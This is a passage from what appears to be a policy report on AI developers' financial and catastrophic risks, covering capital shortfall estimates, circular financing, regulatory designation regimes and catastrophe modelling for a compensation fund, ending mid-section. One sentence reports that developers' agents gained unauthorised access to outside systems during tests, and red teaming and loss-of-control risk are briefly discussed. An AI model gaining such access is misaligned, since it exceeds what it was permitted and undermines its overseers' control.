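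After the crisis, the company's equity is worth W × (1 − LRMES), its debt is unchanged, and its assets equal the sum of the two. It needs equity equal to k times those assets. The formula subtracts the equity it has left from the equity it needs, so a positive result is a shortfall and a negative result is a surplus.

Suppose a developer has equity worth 100 and debt of 50, and its equity is expected to fall by 60% in a crisis. At k = 8%, the result is 0.08 × 50 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.4 = 4 − 36.8 = −32.8, so the developer has no shortfall. If it has also signed leases and purchase contracts worth 600, and an analyst counts them as debt, D rises to 650 and the result becomes 52 − 36.8 = +15.2. The developer now has a shortfall solely because of how the analyst classified its contracts.

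The sign changes once D passes 460, which happens when the analyst counts a little more than two-thirds of the commitments. If the analyst counts all of them, a 44% fall in the value of the shares would be enough to cause a shortfall, compared with almost 96% if the analyst counts none.

Accounting rules do not settle whether to count a developer's long-term computing contracts. A lease generally appears on the balance sheet once it begins, but a lease on an unfinished data centre, or a contract to buy computing in 2029, usually appears only in the notes. The case for counting such contracts is that a developer cannot operate without the computing, but it also receives something in return for each payment and might resell the capacity or renegotiate. US bankruptcy law also caps a landlord's claim for the remaining years of a long property lease, which reduces what a bankrupt developer owes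 but leaves the data centre's owner and its lenders to bear the difference. A supervisor would therefore need to calculate separate figures for the developer and its suppliers, because the developer's can be low when its suppliers' is high.

For the two largest developers, the choice matters less than the example suggests. With the same k and the same 60% fall, a shortfall appears only when debt and commitments exceed 4.6 times the equity value. OpenAI's commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion are about 1.1 times its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion are less than half its value at its stock-market debut. Even if every dollar of these commitments is counted as debt, OpenAI would have a surplus of roughly $350 billion after the fall, and Anthropic would have roughly $660 billion. OpenAI's valuation would have to drop to about $300 billion before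 a further 60% fall produced a shortfall.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI has no daily share price, so W is the valuation from its last funding round, and Anthropic has traded for too short a time to estimate how its shares would behave in a crisis. The 8% ratio comes from banking, where most assets are loans with fairly predictable losses. A company whose assets are mostly expected future sales would need a much higher ratio. Most importantly, SRISK measures solvency, but a developer is more likely to run out of cash. A supervisor would learn more by comparing the payments due over the next year with the developer's cash and likely revenue.

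SRISK is also based on a concern that does not apply to developers, which is that banks short of capital cut lending to everyone else. Developers do not lend to the public, so a developer's capital shortage can harm others only through its suppliers, investors and users.

### Circular financing

The most direct link is through companies that both fund developers and sell to them. In its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023. Investors, led by large cloud companies (hyperscalers), put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. The deals also involved about $650 billion of debt, and the investors received $1.4 trillion in commitments to buy their chips and services. About $320 billion of the debt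 was associated with the companies receiving the money, including debt that investors had guaranteed and other off-balance-sheet obligations.

The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investor's different claims on a company lose value together. Suppose a cloud company has invested 10 in a developer's shares, guaranteed 20 of its debt and signed contracts to sell it 45 of computing at a 30% profit margin. If the developer fails and its lenders recover half of what they are owed, the cloud company loses the 10 it invested, pays 10 on the guarantee and misses 13.5 of expected profit. It may also have built data centres that now have no customer.

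The example also shows that the $1.4 trillion is future revenue, from which the suppliers would have had to pay for chips, power and buildings, and not an estimate of possible losses. In November, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). The October equity and debt add up to $950 billion in nearly the same proportions, so her figure is probably an updated total for much the same financing, not an additional trillion.

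The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has published a wider count. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) identified 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. It classed a relationship as circular if one company also supplied the other at any time in those five years. Circular relationships accounted for 16.1% of the deals between AI companies but 46.4% of their value. In 64% of cases, the investor supplied the company it funded.

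Other AI companies provided 55.2% of the investment that AI companies received, so about a quarter of all incoming investment came through circular deals. The one-quarter estimate is probably too high. If a single supplier joined a large funding round, Frost and colleagues counted the full value of the round because they could not see how much each investor had paid. Their definition also covers pairs of companies whose trade had nothing to do with the investment.

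Circular financing can make good commercial sense. A chip or cloud supplier sees how fast a developer's use is growing, which an outside lender may not, so it can judge the developer's prospects better. The developer secures computing that might otherwise go to a rival. But because the supplier also gains a sale, its willingness to invest gives a supervisor only weak evidence that the developer is sound.

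*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models what happens if the growth does not come. Companies compete for a few dominant positions, so each invests more than is worthwhile for society as a whole. Under the paper's conservative assumptions, total investment is about 50% too high. When revenue disappoints, the companies have to sell specialised AI hardware into a market with few buyers, which lowers prices and increases everyone's losses. In the paper's network analysis, one company's failure can spread to others through their financial links, especially when the network is concentrated. The researchers calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Its results make contagion plausible, but nobody has yet observed a large developer fail.

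### How losses could reach lenders and markets

Official opinion has changed quickly. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that equity had financed most of the AI boom and that a correction would not necessarily spread to the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. By April 2026 the IMF was describing circular financing as a weakness, but said its effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October it listed an AI market correction, government bond yields and cyberattacks as three risks that could sharply tighten financial conditions.

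Growing debt explains much of the change. Hyperscalers' share of the world's investment-grade bond issuance has risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% now, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Their main businesses still earn a lot of money, but AI spending is using up their spare cash. The smaller companies that rent out AI computing have more debt and lower profits, and the IMF regards them as possible weak links (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

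Some private funds, like banks, lend directly to companies. These funds have quadrupled their lending to the AI and IT sectors in five years, and the sectors now make up about 15% of their portfolios, according to Fortune (2026). The funds have lent over $1 trillion in all, so their exposure to these sectors would be $150 billion or more. But much of this may have gone to ordinary software companies, which would not necessarily fail if an AI developer did. Some funds open to small investors have already had to sell assets to repay customers who wanted their money back.

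In Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets*, the IMF economists Athanasios Vamvakidis and Jason Wu describe how such strain could spread. Some lending funds have promised borrowers money on demand, and borrowers could ask for it when the funds are short of cash. Pension funds and insurers hold similar assets and often use the same asset managers, so they could all sell at once. Banks lend to many of these institutions. In the IMF's stress test, capital fell below regulatory limits at banks holding more than a fifth of the world's banking assets. The test covered more than an AI crash, so it indicates how weak some banks are rather than how much they would lose on AI.

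A small episode of forced selling has already happened. The hedge fund Situational Awareness suffered losses in July 2026 on concentrated AI investments made with borrowed money, Realtid reports. Its lenders demanded more collateral, which forced it to sell. The IMF cited the fund as an example of the risk, but the wider market absorbed the sales.

Credit spreads suggest that lenders distinguish sharply between borrowers. BIS's *Progress and peril* describes spreads narrowing before the Iran conflict began in late February, even as AI companies issued record amounts of debt. By autumn, spreads had risen by 557 basis points on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds and by 18 on those of the major cloud companies, according to the Reuters analysis of AI bonds. As a rule of thumb, a spread equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that lenders would lose. If lenders would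 lose 60% in a default, the yearly chance of default has risen by about nine percentage points for CoreWeave and by 0.3 for the cloud companies. Both figures are probably too high, since lenders also demand more compensation when they become nervous.

Bond investors therefore seem to expect trouble among the indebted suppliers, but not trouble that would bring down the hyperscalers. Investors can misprice rare events, as they did in early 2007, when spreads on bank debt were low. Current bond prices are still evidence against a general collapse being close.

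The economic effect could also be moderate. In an IMF scenario reported by Financial Express, a reversal of AI investment leaves global output in 2028 up to 0.4% lower than it would otherwise be, with consumption down 0.6% and investment down 1.3%. This would be a noticeable slowdown, but far smaller than the 2008 crisis.

### Dependence on a few model providers

Essential services could suffer even if every lender were repaid in full. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, argue that shared digital infrastructure and common service providers can turn a problem at one company into a problem for many financial institutions. They are concerned with cyberattacks, but a provider that switched off its service because it could not pay for electricity would affect its customers in much the same way. Insolvency usually gives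 more warning, however.

Figures on this dependence are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of financial companies by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all the model suppliers that respondents named, up from 18% two years earlier. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud providers named. The survey is two years old, and it counts how often respondents named a supplier, not how much they depend on it. A bank that uses a model to summarise meetings therefore counts the same as one that uses it to stop fraudulent payments.

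Supervisors could get a better measure by asking essential users to switch off their main model for a day. Counting rival developers is not a good substitute for this test. A hospital may be able to redirect its software to another model in an afternoon but need weeks to check that the new one is safe for patients. Rivals also need enough chips to serve the extra customers. The failed developer's chips would still exist, but using them would require an agreement with their owners and lenders.

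### Would losses spread, or would rivals take over?

One argument against calling any developer systemically important is that a company funded by shareholders rather than debt can lose its entire value without defaulting on anyone. When the dot-com boom ended in 2000, investors lost trillions of dollars, but the American recession that followed was mild and no large bank failed. Scherer's case for ordinary bankruptcy fits this history.

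The telecommunications company WorldCom is an even better precedent for this side. It carried a large share of the world's internet traffic when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Private lenders provided cash, the network kept running under court protection, and customers hardly noticed. The company emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI.

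But WorldCom had already laid its cables, which are cheap to run and last for decades. A model needs expensive chips and electricity for every answer, so a bankrupt developer would use up cash much faster. WorldCom also failed when the rest of its industry had far too much capacity, which might or might not be true after an AI crash.

Developers have low leverage on their own balance sheets, but this is misleading as a measure of the industry's leverage because suppliers have borrowed against the developers' promises to pay. If a developer fails to pay, the effect on the suppliers' lenders is similar to a default by the developer. The risk is more serious because, as the IMF found, a handful of recipients hold most of the financing and commitments, so one failure could hit several suppliers.

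On present evidence, one developer's failure would probably cause heavy losses among suppliers and investors but not a banking crisis. The hyperscalers could absorb large write-offs. A general loss of confidence would be more dangerous. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) reports the BIS view that hyperscalers could then cut spending, leaving engineering companies, data-centre developers and other suppliers unable to service the debt they took on to expand.

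Keeping one named developer solvent would not stop hyperscalers from cancelling orders, so the financial argument for solvency support is weaker than the contagion figures suggest. The argument for continuity funding depends much less on those figures and mainly on how many essential users could not switch in time, which is what supervisors know least about.

### Why US regulators cannot designate a developer

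Even with good measurements, American officials lack the legal power to act on them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators under the Treasury secretary, can designate companies as systemically important, which brings them under Federal Reserve supervision. But the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the council to designate only nonbank financial companies and payment, clearing and settlement systems. A company generally counts as financial if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. OpenAI and Anthropic sell software and computing, so both fall far below that threshold.

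Several of the 11 factors the council must consider would suit a developer. Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists leverage, off-balance-sheet exposures, links with other important companies and reliance on short-term funding among them. Others, such as a company's importance as a source of credit to households, would not make sense. The law also requires the council to identify risks that arise outside financial markets, so it can study AI developers and make recommendations to its member agencies or to Congress. In its first 15 years, it used its formal power to recommend reforms to agencies only once, for money market funds in 2012.

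The council has been cautious even with financial companies. It has designated four, including AIG and the financing arm of General Electric, and all four had lost the designation by 2018. A designation needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury secretary's. Secretary Bessent has dismissed the idea that the AI boom is a systemic risk, so he would be unlikely to support designating an AI developer.

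The council's guidance has changed with each administration. In 2019 the council decided to address risky activities before designating companies, and to weigh the costs and benefits of each designation. It dropped both requirements in 2023, and the current administration announced a review of the 2023 guidance. The council's 2026 guidance can make designating a financial company harder or easier, but only Congress can extend the designation power to a company that sells AI. The council could already consider designating a large lender or leasing company that finances data centres, if that company met the 85% test.

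The council has a legal duty to promote market discipline by ending the expectation that the government will shield shareholders and creditors from losses. Designating banks and insurers as systemically important has always been in tension with this duty, because lenders may take designation as a sign that the government would step in. Designating AI developers could have the same effect unless the government said what it would and would not pay for.

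### Senator Sanders's definition

A U.S. Senate bill by Bernie Sanders, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, uses the term "systemically important AI activity". A company qualifies if it earns more than $200 million a year from one or more of four activities: AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, and "AI services", which means developing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Officials would not have to examine whether the company's failure would harm anyone. Anthropic earned more than 160 times the threshold in nine months, but many suppliers and robot makers that could fail without much harm to others would also qualify.

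The broad definition makes more sense given the bill's purpose, which is to share the wealth from AI. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the government the same number. A public fund would hold the government's shares, and Congress could spend up to about 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments to the public and on services such as health care.

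The bill also prohibits using the fund's money to help an insolvent AI company or to prevent one from failing. This restriction covers only the fund, so a later Congress could still pay for a rescue from elsewhere in the federal budget. As half-owner of every large AI company, the government would also lose more if one failed. The bill would therefore need a stronger commitment than this clause to make a refusal to rescue these companies credible.

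### The British and European approaches

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and how many financial companies rely on them. The supplier does not need to be a financial company, so an AI developer could qualify.

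Rules from the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators have applied to designated suppliers since January 2025. Suppliers must map what their services depend on, test their resilience, report serious incidents and prepare for the end of a service, including how customers would get their data back. They do not have to hold extra capital or set aside money to keep the service running. The regime covers only services to the financial sector, so it would exclude a developer that hospitals depended on but banks did not. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any suppliers.

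The European Union has a similar regime for finance under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, including Microsoft and Google Cloud but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer whose models reach banks through a large cloud company can therefore stay off the list even when the cloud company is on it.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, to mean the risk that a highly capable general-purpose model will cause widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, almost the same threshold as in Sanders's bill. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of equally capable models have the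 same duties, regardless of their debts, profits or cash reserves.

The AI Act's category is therefore the closest fit for a compensation scheme, and the British test is the closest fit for continuity funding. To decide who qualifies for continuity funding, Congress could adapt the British test and extend it beyond finance, letting health, energy and other regulators each name the developers their sectors depend on. To judge the financial links as well, officials would need suppliers to report how much of their debt depends on each developer.

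## Estimating the size of a catastrophic loss caused by AI

After a government decides which developers a compensation scheme covers, it still has to decide how much money to promise. Insurers estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe models, because these events are too rare for past claims to be a good guide. The same method suits AI, although several of the numbers it requires are missing.

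### From a scenario to a sum of money

A catastrophe model has four parts. The hazard is an event, such as a hurricane of a given strength reaching Miami, and its yearly chance. Exposure is the value of everything in the event's path, and vulnerability is the share of that value the event would destroy. The fourth part, the loss, is exposure multiplied by vulnerability.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a faulty update disables a popular AI model for five days. Businesses use the model for work worth $5 billion a day, and they lose 40% of it because they can't switch models or catch up later. The loss is 5 × $5 billion × 40%, or $10 billion. At a 2% chance, this scenario adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss.

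A modeller does this for thousands of events and combines the results into an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance that losses will exceed any given amount. The table is an invented example with only five possible losses and at most one event a year. Case B is the same as case A except that the largest losses are a little more likely.

| Loss | Yearly chance of at least this loss, case A | Yearly chance, case B |
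|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| $200 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Subtracting each row's chance from the one above gives the chance of a loss of exactly the size in the upper row. In case A, for example, there is an 8% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1.6% chance of losing $10 billion. Multiplying each loss by its chance and adding the results gives an expected yearly loss of $0.67 billion in case A and $1.22 billion in case B.

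The size of a fund depends on how often it is allowed to run out. European insurance rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in all but one year in 200 (0.5%). In case A, the chance of losing more than $10 billion is 0.4%, so $10 billion is enough. In case B it is 0.6%, so the fund needs $50 billion. The difference is this large partly because the table has so few rows. A smooth curve through the same points would put the two funds at about $40 billion and $63 billion.

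If developers paid in the expected loss each year and nobody made a claim, the table's $10 billion fund would take 15 years to fill and its $50 billion fund would take 41 years. Until then, somebody would have to cover any losses larger than the fund's balance.

The trillion-dollar event makes up 41% of the expected loss in case B, although it happens only once in 2,000 years. A modeller can't learn from experience whether its annual chance is really 0.05% or 0.01%. If the tail is fatter still, the expected loss may not converge. For example, if losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in loss size adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest loss the modeller includes.

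### What the incident records show

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether AI is becoming safer per use by comparing incidents with usage, much as road-safety statisticians compare deaths with miles driven. Many of them work for insurers or for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. Their incident index averages four series: publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, and two sets of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on misuse and harmful content. Their usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending.

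Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 checks that left out one or two of the series.

However, the evidence is thin. It covers three yearly figures, the companies' reports mix harm done with harm prevented, and businesses rarely disclose their failures. The one comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues draw only a tentative conclusion about the direction of change.

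For a fund, the total number of incidents matters more than the rate, and the total nearly quadrupled. The cost of each incident also matters, but the index doesn't measure it. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had begun to bring wrongful-death suits against developers. But these cases are only weak evidence of a fatter tail, because the largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the typical incident is no more dangerous.

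In 2026 developers also disclosed that their own agents (AI systems that plan and act with little supervision) had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. These incidents help a modeller describe the hazard but are of little help in estimating the loss. An estimate would also need the cost to each affected organisation and the number of similar tests in which nothing went wrong.

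### Tests in place of loss history

Even good loss records would soon be out of date, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues would therefore supplement claims history with tests of the current system. Performance evaluations estimate how often it fails in normal use. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave, indicates how bad a failure could be.

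Their pricing formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts the result for the system's design, the sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once, and adds the insurer's profit margin. Suppose an agent handles a million transactions a year, tests find two harmful errors per 100,000 transactions, and each error costs $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky sector and 1.25 for simultaneous losses raises it to $150,000. If the insurer's profit is 10% of the premium, the premium is about $167,000.

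The tests give a reasonable basis for the $100,000 but hardly any for the 1.25, which has to account for every catastrophe. Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. A tester who sees no failures in 300,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 100,000. At that rate, a model that performs a billion actions a year could fail 10,000 times. Red teaming finds only the worst outcome the testers managed to produce, and a more skilled attacker might produce a worse one.

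Nuclear insurers are the best precedent for pricing a catastrophe with little data. They estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. Trout and colleagues attribute the insurers' accuracy to their engineers and on-site inspections. An AI insurer would have to repeat this work far more often, because a developer may replace its model within months, whereas a reactor changes little between inspections.

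### Shared dependence on a few models

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, their expected total loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, a fund of $200 million would cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the expected total is the same, but about once in a hundred years they lose $10 billion.

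Many businesses rely on the same few AI suppliers, so one supplier's mistake could cause losses at many of them at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses deploy, citing Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Trout and colleagues estimate that one software supplier's mistake, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

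Losses can also coincide without a common supplier. One attack might work against models from every developer, or a court ruling might make many companies liable at once. Large numbers of agents could trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Researchers have produced failures of this kind in experiments, but no such failure has yet caused a major loss.

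Most companies that build on these models reduce the risk by keeping a second developer's model ready as a backup, and developers reduce it further by repairing known weaknesses quickly. But nobody systematically tracks which agents depend on which models, clouds and tools, so it is unknown how well the backups would work in a widespread failure. Insurers exclude large failures at model providers and cap AI policies at tens of millions of dollars, so their claims records will contain little about the losses that a public commitment would have to cover.

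### Insurers' scenarios and the trillion-dollar claim

Insurers use detailed hypothetical scenarios to estimate the largest losses. Trout and colleagues call for similar scenarios for AI, with estimates of the maximum probable loss and of the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. The nearest existing examples come from cyber insurance.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, the mildest of which would cost $2.2 trillion. The United States would bear $1.1 trillion of the average loss, according to Carrier Management (2023), while cyber insurers worldwide collected only about $9.2 billion in premiums in 2022.

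The likelihood is harder to interpret. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* gives it as roughly 3.3%, or once in 30 years. The expected loss is about $117 billion a year if 3.3% is the annual chance, but about $23 billion a year if it is the chance over the five-year period. A government that misread the figure could set a fee based on this scenario five times too high or too low.

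Trout and colleagues make a similar claim about AI. In their worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. They support this with two older Cambridge cyber scenarios and an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001, not with their own modelling. In the first scenario, from 2014, a saboteur hides a fault in a popular database product. The second, written with Lloyd's in 2015, is an attack on the American power grid that costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most severe version. Both figures are lower than the several trillion dollars in Trout and colleagues' worst case.

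Direct losses of $100 billion would have to be multiplied by 30 to reach a total of $3 trillion. The analogy with the September 11 attacks supports a much smaller multiple. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct loss of life and property in the attacks at $56 billion in 2026 dollars and the total cost at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. For COVID-19, they estimate over $10 trillion in direct health losses and about $20 trillion in total, a multiple of less than two.

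The multiple for 2001 would probably have been higher if the government had not intervened. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks, which grounded airliners and halted construction projects because lenders required the insurance. An AI disaster could have a similar effect on companies that use AI, and frightened investors might withdraw as well.

The IMF estimates that AI will raise American output by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain builds up evenly and a disaster wipes out the first five years of it, a rough calculation puts the loss at about $2.6 trillion. So the claim is possible only if the IMF's upper estimate is right and AI stops contributing to growth altogether. Trout and colleagues scale the same IMF figure for a milder case, in which poor insurance only slows adoption, and get a loss of about $200 billion.

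Most of the trillions in losses would be growth that never happened, and nobody could claim compensation for that. A compensation fund for this disaster would need to be closer to $100 billion, which is still about twice the $50 billion threshold above which Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe practically uninsurable in private markets. The wider economic loss is a reason to pay victims quickly and keep insurance available, but not to build a fund of several trillion dollars.

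### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

When there are no insurance claims or useful tests to draw on, a modeller can survey experts. Trout would base his fee for training runs on a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which is meant to encourage experts to answer honestly even when nobody can check the true answer.

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published the method in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score has two parts:

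Information score = ln(actual share choosing your answer ÷ share the group predicted)

Prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The group's prediction is the geometric mean of its members' predictions. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

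Suppose 100 experts are asked whether a model trained with a given amount of computing power has more than a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage within five years. Forty say yes and predict that 40% will say yes. Sixty say no and predict that only 20% will say yes. The geometric means of their predictions are about 26% for yes and 71% for no. A yes answer therefore gets an information score of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.26), or 0.42, and a no answer gets −0.17. Those who said no also lose 0.10 because their predictions were inaccurate.

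People who said no did worse here, but they could not have known this beforehand. Someone who thinks the risk is high takes their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the whole group will predict. Someone who thinks the risk is low expects the same of the opposite answer. Each therefore expects to score best by answering honestly, provided the others do too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie.

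Prelec's proof assumes many respondents who would interpret the same evidence in the same way. Experts on catastrophic AI risk are few and disagree about what counts as evidence. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes (2012) devised a version of Prelec's method for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people, but the experts' disagreement about evidence remains a problem.

A respondent with money at stake can upset the equilibrium by answering dishonestly. In the example, a developer that privately thinks the answer is yes loses 0.59 points by saying no. If saying no would add $5 million to its fee, each point must be worth about $8.5 million for the developer to answer honestly. At that rate, each of the 40 experts who said yes would earn around $3.5 million.

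Calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers, as Trout proposes, would avoid this expense and make it harder for developers to collude. They could all save money by agreeing to understate the risk, but each could break the agreement and raise its competitors' fees without raising its own. But the same incentive could lead a developer to exaggerate the risk if it thought this would cost its rivals more.

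Collusion can also distort the scores directly. If respondents agree to answer "no" and to predict that hardly anyone else will, "no" looks surprisingly common, although they lose some points for their false predictions. Trout suggests heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a large majority of independent experts. He would also forbid respondents to poll experts just before the survey, because respondents' predictions have to come from their own knowledge.

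The method has done well in tests. Ray Weaver and Prelec (2013) showed people brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist, and asked which they recognised. Those paid according to their scores under the method claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones than control groups, even when the experimenters also paid them to exaggerate. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct and told some that honest answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

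In these tests people reported things they knew about themselves, whereas an expert can be honest about AI catastrophe and still have no reliable idea of its probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, even though the first outcome includes the second. Paying experts to be honest would not correct this kind of inconsistency.

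### Capability thresholds

Developers and European regulators already measure catastrophic risk in another way. Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability in areas such as hacking or biology at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels. It mentions money only in its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not estimate how likely a given model is to cause such harm.

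The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may use words or a scale instead of money.

In a catastrophe model, a capability threshold describes only part of the hazard. Suppose an AI model crosses a threshold for helping with biological attacks. Each year ten people try to misuse it, 1% of them get past its safeguards, 5% of those succeed, and each successful attack causes $1 trillion in losses. The expected loss is then $5 billion a year. If each of the first three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the estimate ranges from about $190 million to $135 billion a year. A capability test mainly helps estimate the 5% success rate.

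The ability to find security flaws can also prevent losses. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to help find security flaws in Firefox and issued 423 fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A more capable model may therefore raise or lower the expected loss, depending on who uses it first. Thresholds are a poor basis for setting the size of a fund, though they are good for deciding when a developer must take precautions.

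### Why no fund can cover extinction

Money compensates people because they can exchange it for things that others produce. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Trout notes that governments are therefore as judgment-proof as companies for existential risks.

A fund could fail to cover the losses from a catastrophe far less severe than human extinction. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated two-thirds or so of a year's national output. A fund large enough to cover a loss of that size would have to hold shares and bonds, which would lose value in the same catastrophe. Shares in AI companies would be a particularly bad investment.

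A government can still charge developers for the risk of extinction to discourage them from taking it. If it valued each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, a 0.01% yearly chance of losing them all would justify a charge of $340 billion a year. No developer could pay this, so the charge would work as a ban until a developer could show that its risk was much lower.

The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead have courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of much larger ones. Trout objects that such accidents may be hard to identify, that courts would be inconsistent in estimating how strongly they indicate the larger risk, and that developers might find spending on lawyers a more reliable way to protect themselves than spending on safety. Both proposals use money to make developers more careful beforehand, which is the only way it can help with the risk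 of extinction.

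## Supervisors' plans for the failure of a developer

Charging a developer for its risks leaves open what happens to its models and customers if it runs out of money. Bank supervisors prepare for bank failures through resolution, an official procedure for closing, selling or restructuring a failing company while its essential functions continue. They require large banks to plan for resolution while the banks are still healthy.

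Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI developers have been preparing for the political aftermath of a disaster, which is different from preparing for insolvency.

Anthropic is unlikely to need an insolvency plan soon. When its share sale closed on 20 November, underwriters had bought an extra 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $12 billion at the offer price, and the company had already raised over $100 billion. Its computing bills for the year to September 2027 come to about $70.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

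Anthropic's position could still worsen quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computing, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, it had only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract.

### What a bank's plan contains

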